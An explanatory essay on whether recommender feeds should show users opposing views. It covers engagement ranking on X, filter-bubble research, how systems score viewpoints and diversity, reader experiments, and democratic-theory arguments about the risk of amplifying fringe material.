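# Showing Opposing Views in Recommender Systems, and the Risk of Promoting Extreme Material

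## How recommenders choose, and why critics want them to show the other side

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that picks a few items for a user from a very large pool and ranks them. Facebook's feed, the YouTube home page and TikTok's "For You" page are all recommenders, and much of what people read and watch about politics now reaches them this way. Since the early 2000s, critics have wanted people online to see more counterpoints, meaning items that take a different position from the user's own on the same question. Opponents reply that showing counterpoints would also bring in extreme or crackpot material, and that keeping such material out would require someone to decide which questions still have another side. Both camps rely on assumptions about how feeds work and how people react to views they dislike, and researchers have tested many of these assumptions.

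### How a feed is made

On the first social networks, users followed accounts and saw what those accounts posted. Resharing then let posts spread from person to person, well beyond their authors' followers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes a third design, now growing relative to the other two, in which a platform shows each user the posts they are most likely to react to, whoever wrote them. TikTok relies almost entirely on this third design, while most platforms mix all three.

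X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced how the 2025 version handles posts. When someone opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the person follows and others from accounts they don't follow, found using models of their interests. Machine-learning models then predict how likely the person is to respond to each post in various ways, such as liking, reposting or replying to it. Filters before and after this step remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety. The remaining posts appear in the timeline, with advertisements between them.

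The score that orders the posts is a weighted sum, which Li and Gao (2026) give in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* as $S = \sum_k w_k p_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the company gives that reaction. In the code that Twitter released in March 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, a newer release in January 2026 left it unclear how content was weighted. X published weights that August, and the weight of a reply had fallen to 5.0.

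The table compares two posts that could fill one place in a liberal user's feed. The probabilities are invented, and the last column keeps the 2023 weights for likes and reposts.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's post that the user agrees with | 10% | 2% | 1% | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| An infuriating post by a conservative stranger | 2% | 0.5% | 4% | 0.555 | 0.215 |

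The stranger's post ranks higher under either weight only because of replies, since the user is five times as likely to like the friend's. An angry reply counts as much as a grateful one. The real formula has more terms, including one that counts against the stranger's post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* points out that predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", also carries a high weight.

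Outsiders can only partly check this. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the running code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X left out of the release, and the problem got worse when X built its own language model, Grok, into moderation and ranking. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that his company is also merging language models into its recommenders.

### What engagement ranking rewards

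Engagement ranking orders items by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. Platforms use it largely because they can measure whether each post gets a reaction. A company may want contented users and advertising income, but nobody can tell how much showing one post at a given moment adds to either. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook has ranked by a weighted mix of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube by expected watch time. Until 2012 YouTube ranked by clicks, and clickbait thumbnails were widespread.

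In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued, as critics often do, that engagement metrics only weakly track what users care about and that optimizing for them has side effects, including political radicalization. They later added a note conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative". There is better evidence on the narrower question of what engagement ranking shows people.

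*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* describes an experiment with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each user, and the first ten from a newest-first list of the accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets, mixed together. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the newest-first list. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the ranked feed's political tweets, compared with 38% in the newest-first list. Users also said they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than those in the newest-first list.

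In the same experiment, political opponents wrote 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed and 11% of those in the newest-first list, which counts against the view that feeds hide the other side. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see, hostility fell, but largely because fewer tweets from opponents appeared. Engagement ranking was already showing users some opposing views, but these tended to be ones that made people angry.

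Later work on X has similar findings. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study in which Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users about their values and compared the answers with their feeds. People engaged more with posts they disagreed with, and posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the "For You" page. Li and Gao view replies more favorably, classing them as slow, thoughtful acts. In their collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with tweets linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for tweets linking to high-credibility sites that had the same total engagement. The two interpretations are hard to reconcile, because some replies are thoughtful and others are angry outbursts, and a weighted sum counts both the same way.

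Popularity-based rankings also depend on who clicks. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports experiments with ranked lists of news, in which people with more extreme views engaged more actively. "Extreme" here means far from the middle of the range of positions people hold; an extreme view can be true. These people's activity pushed the items they favoured up the list for everyone else, and clicks on extreme content rose by about 20%. The experiments used hard news, which is already contentious, so the figure may not apply to less contentious subjects.

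### From the "Daily Me" to the opposing-viewpoints button

The wish to show people the other side is older than these feeds. In 1995 the technologist Nicholas Negroponte predicted a "Daily Me", a newspaper that each reader would design personally. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, took the idea as a warning. His book *Republic.com* (2001) argued that a democracy needs its citizens to encounter subjects and opinions they did not choose, and that the internet makes these easy to avoid. One remedy he suggested, according to a review in Nieman Reports, was for government to make websites link to sites with opposing views. *The Polarization of Extremes* (Sunstein, 2007) repeated the concern, giving the example of a reader who wants essays calling climate change a hoax and can now find exactly that.

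In Sunstein's early account, readers choose what they see. The internet activist Eli Pariser instead blamed the software. His filter-bubble hypothesis, set out in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), is that personalization by companies such as Google and Facebook narrows what each person sees without the person noticing. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey of the research, distinguishes filter bubbles from echo chambers, which are social settings where like-minded people are densely connected and hear mostly from one another. A person could be in a filter bubble without being in an echo chamber, or the reverse.

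As critics came to blame software, they proposed a software feature as the remedy. AllSides' *What if Facebook Gave Us an Opposing-Viewpoints Button?* (2016) carries a Wall Street Journal piece about an imagined switch that would turn a conservative feed liberal or the reverse. The piece also presented a tool for viewing two streams of posts. In a radio interview that WKMS (2017) carried, Sunstein endorsed an opposing-viewpoints button or slider. Two months later, according to PJ Media's *Former Obama Official Suggests ‘Opposing Viewpoints Button’ for Facebook* (2017), Sunstein urged Facebook to experiment with the button, admitted that users might ask "why are they sending me this nonsense?", and cautioned the company against curating content by policy position. Sixteen years earlier, the proposal had been a legal duty on websites rather than an optional feature for users.

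Twitter then took up the idea. In an August 2018 interview carried in the Daily Herald's *CEO says he's rethinking the core of how Twitter works*, Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, said the company was experimenting with features to promote alternative viewpoints in the timeline, to address misinformation and reduce echo chambers. That same week, Twitter was struggling over whether to carry Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist behind InfoWars, at all. It had just suspended him for seven days, after virtually every other major platform had removed him, as CJR's *Why we shouldn’t take Jack Dorsey seriously* (2018) pointed out.

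### How far people are cut off

People are less cut off from opposing views than Pariser feared. A literature review by the Reuters Institute at Oxford found echo chambers much less widespread than people commonly assume, and no support for the filter-bubble hypothesis. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every active adult Facebook user in the United States in 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups and 14.7% from sources on the other side; the rest came from sources that leaned neither way. For 20.6% of users, more than three quarters of the feed came from like-minded sources. These figures include non-political posts, and political content made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

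Researchers who map who is connected to whom tend to find echo chambers, while those who measure what people see, or ask about everything they read and watch, tend not to. Results also differ between left-leaning and right-leaning users. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X just after the 2024 US election, each operated by a language model playing a fixed character. Compared with the chronological feed, the "For You" feed amplified right-leaning posts for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, and it showed right-leaning accounts fewer left-leaning posts. Simulated clicks are weaker evidence than real users' clicks, but the result suggests that one platform can widen one group's view while narrowing another's. *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral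 perceptions* (Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu, 2026) suggests that feeds may create an illusion of diversity while amplifying partisan material. Most people's feeds seem to give them a skewed sample of the other side rather than seal them in a bubble.

### What polarization means, and how large an effect is

Many people who support showing counterpoints hope it will reduce polarization, which can be ideological or affective. Ideological polarization is the distance between groups in their positions on issues, such as between the average Democrat and the average Republican on immigration. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Two parties could agree on most policy and still detest each other. One measure of affective polarization is whether people would be unhappy to see a son or daughter marry someone from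 another party. According to a summary of Sunstein's argument posted by the University of North Carolina, the share of Republicans who would be unhappy rose from 5% in 1960 to 49% in 2010, and the share of Democrats rose from 4% to 33%.

Survey researchers often measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer. Respondents rate each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. The researcher then subtracts each respondent's rating of the other party from the rating they gave their own. Somebody who gives their own party 80 and the other party 25 has a gap of 55 points.

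Studies use different scales, so experimenters usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. The effect is the difference between the treated and untreated groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. If thermometer gaps had a standard deviation of 30 points, an effect of 0.03 SD would be about 1 point, and an effect of 0.3 SD would be 9 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.3 SD would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 62nd percentile, while a shift of 0.03 SD would move them to about the 51st.

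An average effect of 0.03 SD could mean that everybody moved by 1 point, or that nine people in ten didn't move and the tenth moved by 9. And a study that finds "no effect" can only rule out effects above a certain size. Nyhan and colleagues, who also ran an experiment that cut like-minded content by about a third, could rule out effects on attitudes of 0.12 SD or more, which is 3.6 points on the scale above, but not an effect of 0.03 SD.

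### The dilemma

Sunstein's climate example shows a problem with the proposal. If a rule treats both readers alike, sending climate science to the reader of hoax essays means also sending hoax essays to the reader of climate science. Views like those in the hoax essays are fringe, meaning that few people who have studied the matter hold them. Many would also call the question settled, because the evidence or expert agreement leaves no serious competing answer.

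A recommender that picks opposing views without a filter will show some users fringe material. A liberal on Twitter in 2018, for example, might have been shown Alex Jones. If the company filters out such material, someone has to judge which questions are settled and decide, for instance, whether an essay calling climate change a hoax counts as the other side of a debate.

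## What counts as an opposing view, and how a machine finds one

A company that wants its recommender to show people opposing views has to define those views in terms a computer can look up. It has to choose which categories to include in the mix and what share of the recommendations each should get. Then it has to assign a position to every article and every reader, and many of the errors occur in this step.

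### Sources, stances and arguments

People who ask for balance may want a mix of sources, a mix of stances on one question, or a mix of arguments. Suppose someone is reading about a proposed carbon tax. Articles from three newspapers with different owners are a mix of sources, even if all three papers back the tax. An article for the tax and an article against it are a mix of stances. Two articles against the tax are a mix of arguments if one writer objects that it will hurt poor households and the other that it is too weak to cut emissions.

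Communication researchers often describe differences in argument as differences in framing. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (Mulder, Inel and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard definition, in which a frame defines a problem, names its causes, passes moral judgement on them and recommends a remedy. The software described in the paper looked for these parts in Dutch opinion pieces and built reading lists from pieces that differed in them. As it gave more weight to varied framing, the lists contained fewer publishers, apparently because it kept picking the same few unusual articles.

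Most platforms already diversify their feeds, but usually for reasons other than showing opposing views. Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023), in *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, cite Instagram, which avoids showing several posts from the same person, and TikTok, which breaks up runs of similar videos about dieting or breakups. Neither practice requires knowing anyone's politics. Bengani and colleagues also point out that re-ordering cannot fix a poor set of candidate posts. If none of the posts X gathers for a user takes the other side, for example, no ranking rule can add one.

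### How large a share each side gets

Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Recommenders with a mission* that the right share for each opinion depends on what news is for. They worked out what a recommender should do under four theories of democracy. Under a participatory theory, opinions should appear in proportion to how common they are. A deliberative theory calls for equal shares, so that people can compare the arguments. A critical theory gives the largest shares to opinions that people rarely hear, to provide them with a platform. A liberal theory leaves the choice to readers, even if they mostly want light entertainment. They don't rank the theories, and they say that each media company should choose its own.

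The table divides twenty places in a feed among four positions on high rents. The support figures are invented. In the last column, each position's share of places is inversely proportional to its support.

| Position | Public support | Proportional | Equal | Inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build more homes | 60% | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| Cap rents | 25% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Subsidize tenants | 10% | 2 | 5 | 6 |
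| Do nothing | 5% | 1 | 5 | 11 |

Equal shares depend on how someone lists the positions. If the company splits "cap rents" into national caps and local caps, there are five positions with four places each, and rent caps go from five places to eight even though support for them hasn't changed. Proportional shares avoid this because the two new positions would divide the same five places.

Proportional shares require a figure for support, and the result depends on whose support the company counts. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe proportional shares as representative of society, but their formula compares the feed with the pool of available articles. If a quarter of the public wants rent caps but newspapers rarely write about them, a feed that mirrors the newspapers will under-represent that quarter. A company could also measure support among reliable sources, which is the idea behind due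 weight.

### More than two sides

In the rent example, the positions also have no obvious opposites. Someone who wants more building may face objections from rent-cap campaigners on the left and from homeowners on the right who like their street as it is, so no midpoint separates this person from a single opposing side. A company can treat the positions as separate categories, which allows any number of them, but the categories don't show which positions are close together.

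People, like questions, can be hard to place on a single left-right scale. In *Constructing Political Coordinates*, Earl, Ding and colleagues (2025) worked from a Pew survey that sorted Americans into nine political types, including "market skeptic Republicans" and "disaffected Democrats". If −1 is the liberal end and +1 the conservative end, someone at −0.8 on taxes and +0.8 on abortion has an average of 0. A system with one number per person would treat them as a centrist, although there are people who strongly disagree with them on both questions.

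Earl and colleagues instead profile each reader topic by topic. They then search the reading histories of people with different biases for articles whose slant differs from what the reader has already read on the same topic. This fits the meaning of a counterpoint much better than a single left–right score does. But they simulated their readers from the survey, so the work cannot show how real people with mixed views would respond.

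### Putting a number on a stance

The easiest way to score an article is to give it the score of its outlet. AllSides grades American outlets on a five-step scale from very liberal to very conservative, using both public opinion and expert judgement. Earl and colleagues gave each of 40,000 articles from 41 outlets its outlet's grade. A conservative guest column in a liberal newspaper therefore counts as liberal, and so does the same paper's plain report of a budget vote. An outlet that leans right on taxes and left on immigration will also get the wrong grade on at least one of those issues.

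Another method scores an article by who shares it rather than by its text. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Factors in Recommending Contrarian Content on Social Media*, mapped who retweeted whom among 6,764 Twitter users discussing the 2016 US election. Their software split the users into two camps and scored each user by how quickly a random path through the retweets reached the most prominent accounts on either side. An article's score was the average score of the people who shared it. This works in any language, but an article that one camp shares in praise and the other in scorn scores near zero, as if only moderates had shared it.

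Garimella and colleagues also asked users to compare two items, one that the software had picked mainly as agreeable and one mainly as contrarian. Of the 93 who replied, 57 disagreed more with the contrarian item, as expected, but 22 disagreed more with the supposedly agreeable one. The prediction was therefore backwards for nearly one in four, though this error rate is very rough because only 1.4% of those contacted replied.

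Language models can classify an article from its own text, which ought to be better than relying on the outlet's grade, but much depends on the labels they learn from. Earl and colleagues trained a classifier to sort articles into left, center and right from their titles and descriptions, using outlet grades as the correct answers. A classifier trained this way can do well by recognizing an outlet's house style. If it correctly labels a conservative guest column in a left-graded outlet, that counts as an error. High accuracy would therefore show that the classifier agrees with the outlet grades, but not necessarily that it classifies individual articles correctly.

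Other systems identify viewpoints more crudely. Li, Heitz and colleagues (2025), in *D-RDW*, treat the political parties an article mentions as its viewpoint, so an attack on the government and a defense of it can be put in the same category. To measure such mistakes, researchers need articles whose stance people have already agreed on. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, had no such articles to test the software that labelled their news stories, and they conceded they could not determine its quality.

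Readers' political leanings are also hard to measure. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, estimated the leanings of 102 Americans by asking whether they agreed with statements on eleven topics. Republicans outnumbered Democrats 47 to 35, yet the software gave most people a liberal feed at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that these Republicans may have held unusually liberal views, or that opinion had moved left since Pew's 2017 survey, on which they based the statements. The statements may also be poor measures of political leaning. Plenty of conservatives would agree with one of them, "Good diplomacy is the best way for the U.S. to ensure peace".

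### Two rules for choosing a counterpoint

Suppose the scores are right. The recommender still needs a rule for trading relevance, meaning how well an item is predicted to suit the user, against difference. One option is a weighted score:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{relevance} + \lambda\cdot\text{distance from the user}$$

Distance is the gap between the item's stance and the user's, and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much distance counts. When $\lambda$ is 0, only relevance counts. The alternative is a quota, which reserves a place for the most relevant item whose stance is on the opposite side of the midpoint from the user's.

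Take a user at −0.4, six items and three places to fill. The last column uses a $\lambda$ of 0.2.

| Item | Relevance | Stance | Distance from user | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.85 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.80 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| D | 0.60 | +0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| E | 0.55 | +0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| F | 0.50 | +0.9 | 1.3 | 0.66 |

Ranking by relevance alone picks A, B and C, all from the user's own side. The weighted score with $\lambda = 0.2$ picks the same three, so a company could adopt the rule without changing its recommendations. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.25 replaces C with F, the most extreme of the six items. A one-place quota gives A, B and D. It lowers the list's average relevance from 0.85 to 0.78 but guarantees that the user sees an item from across the midpoint.

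The two rules also treat items on the user's own side differently. An item at −1.0 would be 0.6 away from this user, as far as D, so the weighted score would give both items the same score for distance, even though the one at −1.0 is a stronger version of the user's own view. The quota ignores distance and depends on which side of the midpoint an item falls. For a user at −0.05, an item at +0.05 would fill the reserved place while expressing almost the same view as the user's.

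Designers of real systems use variations on both rules. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe a quota as a constraint on the recommender, which picks the most relevant list that gives each group of items a minimum amount of exposure. Higher positions count as more exposure. Li and colleagues fixed the shares in a list of twenty articles from a Danish newspaper. They gave 15% each to articles mentioning only government parties, only opposition parties, both, and independent or foreign parties, and 40% to articles mentioning no party. When the software cannot meet every quota with twenty articles, it builds a shorter list that does and fills the remaining places at random.

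Mulder and colleagues used a weighted rule, Maximal Marginal Relevance, which measures an item's distance from the items already on the list and ignores the reader's position. A liberal could get a list that ranges from mildly to fiercely liberal and still counts as diverse. (In their formula $\lambda$ is the weight on relevance, so raising it reduces the weight on diversity, the opposite of its effect in the formula above.) Liu and colleagues scored articles partly on agreement, with 30% of the weight on how well an article's stance matches the reader's.

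### Scoring a whole list

Engineers also measure how diverse a finished list is. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive measures, which capture how varied the items are, from normative ones, which compare the list with some idea of what a democracy needs. The usual descriptive measure is the average difference between pairs of items. An article on football and one on farming would score well on this measure even though they don't present opposing views.

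In their 2020 paper, Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five normative measures:

- Calibration is how closely a list matches the reader's usual topics and reading level.
- Fragmentation is how far different readers see different news events.
- Activation is how emotional the articles are.
- Representation is how the shares of different viewpoints compare with a target.
- Alternative voices is how much people from minority groups appear.

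RADio, published two years later, turned all five into one kind of calculation. It compares two distributions, such as the viewpoints in a list and the viewpoints in the pool of available articles, and returns a number between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). The recommended version is the Jensen–Shannon distance:

$$d(P,Q)=\sqrt{H(M)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(P)-\tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)}$$

$P$ is the pool, $Q$ is the list and $M$ is the average of the two. $H$ is entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads over its categories. Readers pay less attention further down the list, so RADio counts the first item fully, the second as a half and the third as a third.

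The pool of six items above is half left and half right. In the list A, B, D, the left-leaning items A and B have a combined weight of 1.5 and D has 0.33, so the list is 82% left and scores 0.29. The list A, B, C scores 0.56. If the recommender moves D above A and B in the first list, the score drops from 0.29 to 0.04, although the reader gets the same three articles.

Swapping D for F doesn't change the representation score, because the formula uses only the labels "left" and "right". Vrijenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats two left-wing parties as no more alike than an extreme left-wing party and an extreme right-wing one. A good representation score therefore doesn't indicate how extreme the counterpoints are.

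A recommender built on the critical theory should have a high score, because its viewpoints and voices should differ as much as possible from those in the pool. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested six recommenders on articles from MSN News. The one that chose articles at random did best by this standard, but they didn't treat that as a reason to recommend it.

Of the measures, "alternative voices" sounds closest to what critics of feeds want, but it is the least reliable. The 2020 version is a ratio that compares the fraction of the pool's mentions of minority people that appear in a feed with the same fraction for everyone else. If the pool has 100 mentions of minority people and 900 of everyone else, and a feed has 2 and 8, the ratio is (2/100) ÷ (8/900), or 2.25. A ratio above 1 means that minority people get a larger share of mentions in the feed than in the pool, although the paper's explanation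 has this backwards. The paper also warns that being mentioned isn't the same as having a voice, since an article may mention people only to criticize them.

Computing the alternative voices score requires deciding who belongs to a minority. RADio's software treated named people as minority voices if it could not match them to a Wikipedia page, so a famous civil rights leader would count as a majority voice and an obscure bank manager as a minority one. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) uses the same name for a measure of how far the frames in a list differ from those in the user's reading history, so two systems with the same alternative voices score could have almost nothing in common.

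### What readers did with diversified lists

The early tests with readers were small. In *Same, Same, but Different*, Tintarev, Sullivan and colleagues (2018) asked 15 people to imagine they had just read an article on a subject such as tax reform, then choose which of two others to read next. Ten chose the article ranked on relevance alone and five chose the one from a diversified list. If everyone had chosen at random, ten or more would have picked the relevance-ranked article about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that readers dislike diversified lists.

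It's also unclear whether the diversified articles took a different view. The software gave 45% of the weight to how positive and how confident the writing sounded. On those two features, a gloomy liberal article is far from a cheerful one, while furious articles from opposite camps can look much the same.

Mulder and colleagues ran a much larger test on Blendle, a Dutch news app. They randomly divided 2,076 active users into two groups and, for two weeks, showed both groups three recommendations under selected articles. They ranked one group's recommendations by relevance and the other's only by diversity of framing. Readers clicked at least one recommendation in 31% of the relevance-ranked sets and 25% of the diversified ones. After opening an article, the two groups were about equally likely to finish it and to mark it as a favorite.

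Mulder and colleagues concluded that reading behavior was largely comparable. That seems fair for a setting that gave relevance no weight, though a company would notice a fifth fewer clicks. Presentation also seemed to matter, since readers in the diversified group were more likely to open articles with a picture.

The Blendle result has a similar weakness to the Delft one. In trials before the launch, the diversity score rose from 0.55 to 0.79, but that score measured differences in topic and news category. Relevance to the subject fell from 0.58 to 0.27, so some of the "diverse" articles may have covered a slightly different subject without presenting an opposing view. Nobody asked the readers whether they had noticed other viewpoints. The users were also people who often clicked on recommendations, and 18 of the 24 articles in the test were about the coronavirus.

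Readers had a clearer preference when the contrast was openly political. In the Twitter survey by Garimella and colleagues, 51 of the 93 people enjoyed the agreeable item more and 19 enjoyed the contrarian one more. Seven enjoyed an item they disagreed with, the outcome the researchers ultimately hoped for.

Liu and colleagues ran the newest of these tests in late 2021 and published it in 2024. Their 102 readers each voted 30 articles up or down. Half also had sliders that showed where the system had placed them on each topic, and they could move these left or right. On average, the slider group moved their feeds towards the center, and those who began with the more extreme feeds moved the most. Those who began with the mildest feeds drifted away from it.

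The range of stances in the feed shrank by about the same amount in both groups, 0.16 without sliders and 0.17 with them, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system's reward for agreement probably caused some of this narrowing. The narrowing is better supported than the differences between the groups, none of which passed the stricter statistical threshold that Liu and colleagues set because they ran several tests.

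## Reasons for and against showing people views they did not ask for

In the tests with real readers, most people preferred political items they agreed with, so supporters of showing counterpoints can't justify it by what people enjoy. They argue instead that reading opposing views helps people understand their own, or that it makes democracy work better. Each argument faces a serious objection, and the two also imply different things about what a good feed would contain.

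### Mill and the untested opinion

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of the first argument in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill opposed silencing any opinion, partly because it might be true. But he thought even a false opinion was worth hearing, because people who have never had to defend a true belief don't know the grounds for it and gradually forget what it means. For example, someone who favors free trade but has never heard a good case for tariffs can't say where that case is wrong or where it is right.

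Mill thought people should hear opposing arguments in their most persuasive form from someone who believed them, not just in a summary from their own teachers. If no such person existed, they should imagine the strongest objections a devil's advocate could devise. A recommender built on this advice would pick the best argument against the user's position, whereas engagement ranking doesn't select for the quality of arguments.

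Nobody can test more than a small share of what they believe. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the example of antibiotics, which most patients cannot evaluate. They trust a doctor and the system of exams, licences and journals behind the doctor. Even a climate scientist has to trust statisticians, chemists and programmers. A reader who meets a clever argument against antibiotics often can't tell whether it is sound, and may come away with a less accurate opinion than before. Mill's argument is more convincing for questions that people can judge from their own values and experience, such as whether a town should raise taxes to pay for parks.

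Mill also conceded that free discussion often makes committed partisans more sectarian, because they reject a truth more violently when an opponent states it. He expected the benefit to go to calmer bystanders. Supporters of counterpoints rarely mention this concession, but if he was right, counterpoints would do the least for committed partisans, who are the main concern of critics of feeds.

### Reasons or open conflict

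The deliberative argument is about what citizens owe each other. Laws bind even the people who voted against them. Deliberative theorists, most influentially the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, hold that such laws are legitimate only if citizens can debate them by exchanging reasons. A homeowner who has never heard why tenants want a rent cap can't answer them or offer a compromise. Showing the homeowner the tenants' view may be useful even if it changes nobody's mind, because the homeowner learns what the tenants want and why.

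Deliberation, however, requires people to reply to each other on equal terms, and a feed can show a tenant's post to a homeowner without the two ever exchanging a word. Showing counterpoints could give people something to debate, but something else would have to get them to reply to each other.

Agonistic theorists think the deliberative ideal is itself mistaken. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* describes the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's version of this view. She argues that some political conflicts have no rational solution. Liberty and equality conflict, for instance, and any settlement between them favors one and limits the other. When people call such a settlement a rational consensus, they make its opponents look unreasonable and exclude them from the discussion. Mouffe wants democracies to keep the conflict in the open, with room for anger and passion as well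 as calm argument.

But she wants limits on conflict. Her theory distinguishes adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to take part, from enemies, who want to exclude or destroy each other. *Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* applies this distinction to the coronavirus pandemic. An agonistic recommender would show content from furious opponents of lockdowns and from people skeptical of vaccines, but not content that portrays those in power as criminals intent on harming the population.

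Mouffe's distinction between adversaries and enemies is hard to apply, and a recommender could easily get it wrong. Showing people many provocative posts about immigration might turn adversaries into enemies. One proposal is to estimate how much provocation each user can take before they start to see the other side as illegitimate, but no software can do that reliably. Engagement ranking shows the risk, since it already spreads much of the hostility that Mouffe wants to avoid. Other theorists also object that she caricatures Habermas, whose account of public debate may leave more room for passion than she allows.

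### Each theory wants a different feed

Designers who accept that diversity serves democracy still have to decide which theory of democracy they mean. *Exposure diversity as a design principle for recommender systems* (Helberger, Karppinen and D’Acunto, 2018) compares three perspectives and what each would require of a recommender. The perspectives call for different measures of success, as well as the different shares of space discussed earlier.

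| Perspective | What the recommender does | Signs of success |
|---|---|---|
| Individual autonomy | Shows users what other options exist and lets them change the settings | Users are satisfied and make use of the settings |
| Deliberative | Puts opposing arguments on a question in contact with each other | People engage with opposing views and refer to them in debate |
| Adversarial (agonistic) | Deliberately favors marginalized and controversial voices | Minority views become more visible, and more people take part in politics |

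If a user tries a feed with counterpoints for a week and then turns them off, the feature worked from the autonomy perspective, because the user made an informed choice, but failed from the deliberative perspective. An adversarial designer might see the user's annoyance as a sign that the posts had challenged something. These designers have different goals, so no experiment could settle which of them is right.

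Helberger and colleagues don't choose between the perspectives. They expect companies to provide the first and some of the second, since variety can keep customers interested, and they suggest that public broadcasters might take on the third. A survey of 1,400 people in the Netherlands gives some support to this division. Most valued being broadly informed, and they expected this of public broadcasters and online news sites more than of social media.

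### Missing views and distrusted views

All these arguments assume that people who see an opposing view will consider it. Nguyen thinks this depends on why they weren't hearing it before. In an epistemic bubble, other views are missing, often by accident. For example, a person who gets news from friends who are all aesthetics professors may hear all about new operas but not about their country's slide into fascism. In an echo chamber, members have learned to distrust everyone outside. This sense of "echo chamber" is narrower than the one used earlier.

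Exposure to other views can burst a bubble, because the person inside has no particular reason to reject them. In an echo chamber, exposure may do nothing or make matters worse. Leaders often tell members to expect attacks from outsiders, so each attack confirms their prediction. Nguyen's example is Pizzagate, a conspiracy theory about a child-trafficking ring in a Washington pizza restaurant. A believer entered the restaurant with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. Members of the online forum where the theory had spread concluded that he was a paid actor.

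People can reason correctly and still become more confident in a belief after reading a report that disputes it. Suppose two people each think it 80% likely that a politician has covered up a crime, and both read a newspaper report that clears the politician. The first trusts the newspaper, and thinks it would print such a report 90% of the time if the politician were innocent and 10% of the time if guilty. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, this person's confidence should fall from 80% to 31%. The second thinks the newspaper is in on the cover-up, and would clear the politician 90% of the time if innocent and 99% of the time if guilty. This person's confidence should rise to 81%. The rise is small because they expect the newspaper to clear the politician in either case, so the report gives them almost no information. With these invented numbers, distrust mostly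 makes the opposing view useless rather than harmful.

Nguyen infers from the case of Derek Black that trust has to come before exposure. Black grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and was a teenage star of the movement's talk radio. At college, a Jewish student named Matthew Stevenson began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners and slowly earned Black's trust, and Black eventually abandoned the movement. A recommender can't befriend a user, but it could favor counterpoints from people the user already trusts, such as showing a conservative user another conservative who supports a carbon tax. A determined group can still expel its dissenters, though.

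Some philosophers doubt that bubbles are as fragile as Nguyen suggests. Pollock (2024), in *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance*, argues that outsiders are hard to understand even for people willing to listen, because speakers leave so much unsaid. "There is milk in the fridge" can mean that there is enough for a latte or that someone still needs to wipe up a spill, and housemates know which from the context. A political post written for allies also relies on context, such as shared jokes and assumptions about who is to blame. Someone on the other side may misread it, so a recommender that simply shows people their opponents' posts may teach them very little.

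Philosophers also disagree about whether everyone should want to escape bubbles and echo chambers. Nguyen accepts that an anti-Nazi in Germany in the 1930s would have been right to distrust most people. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble (2022)* argues against philosophers who defend some bubbles, saying that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem for the people in them.

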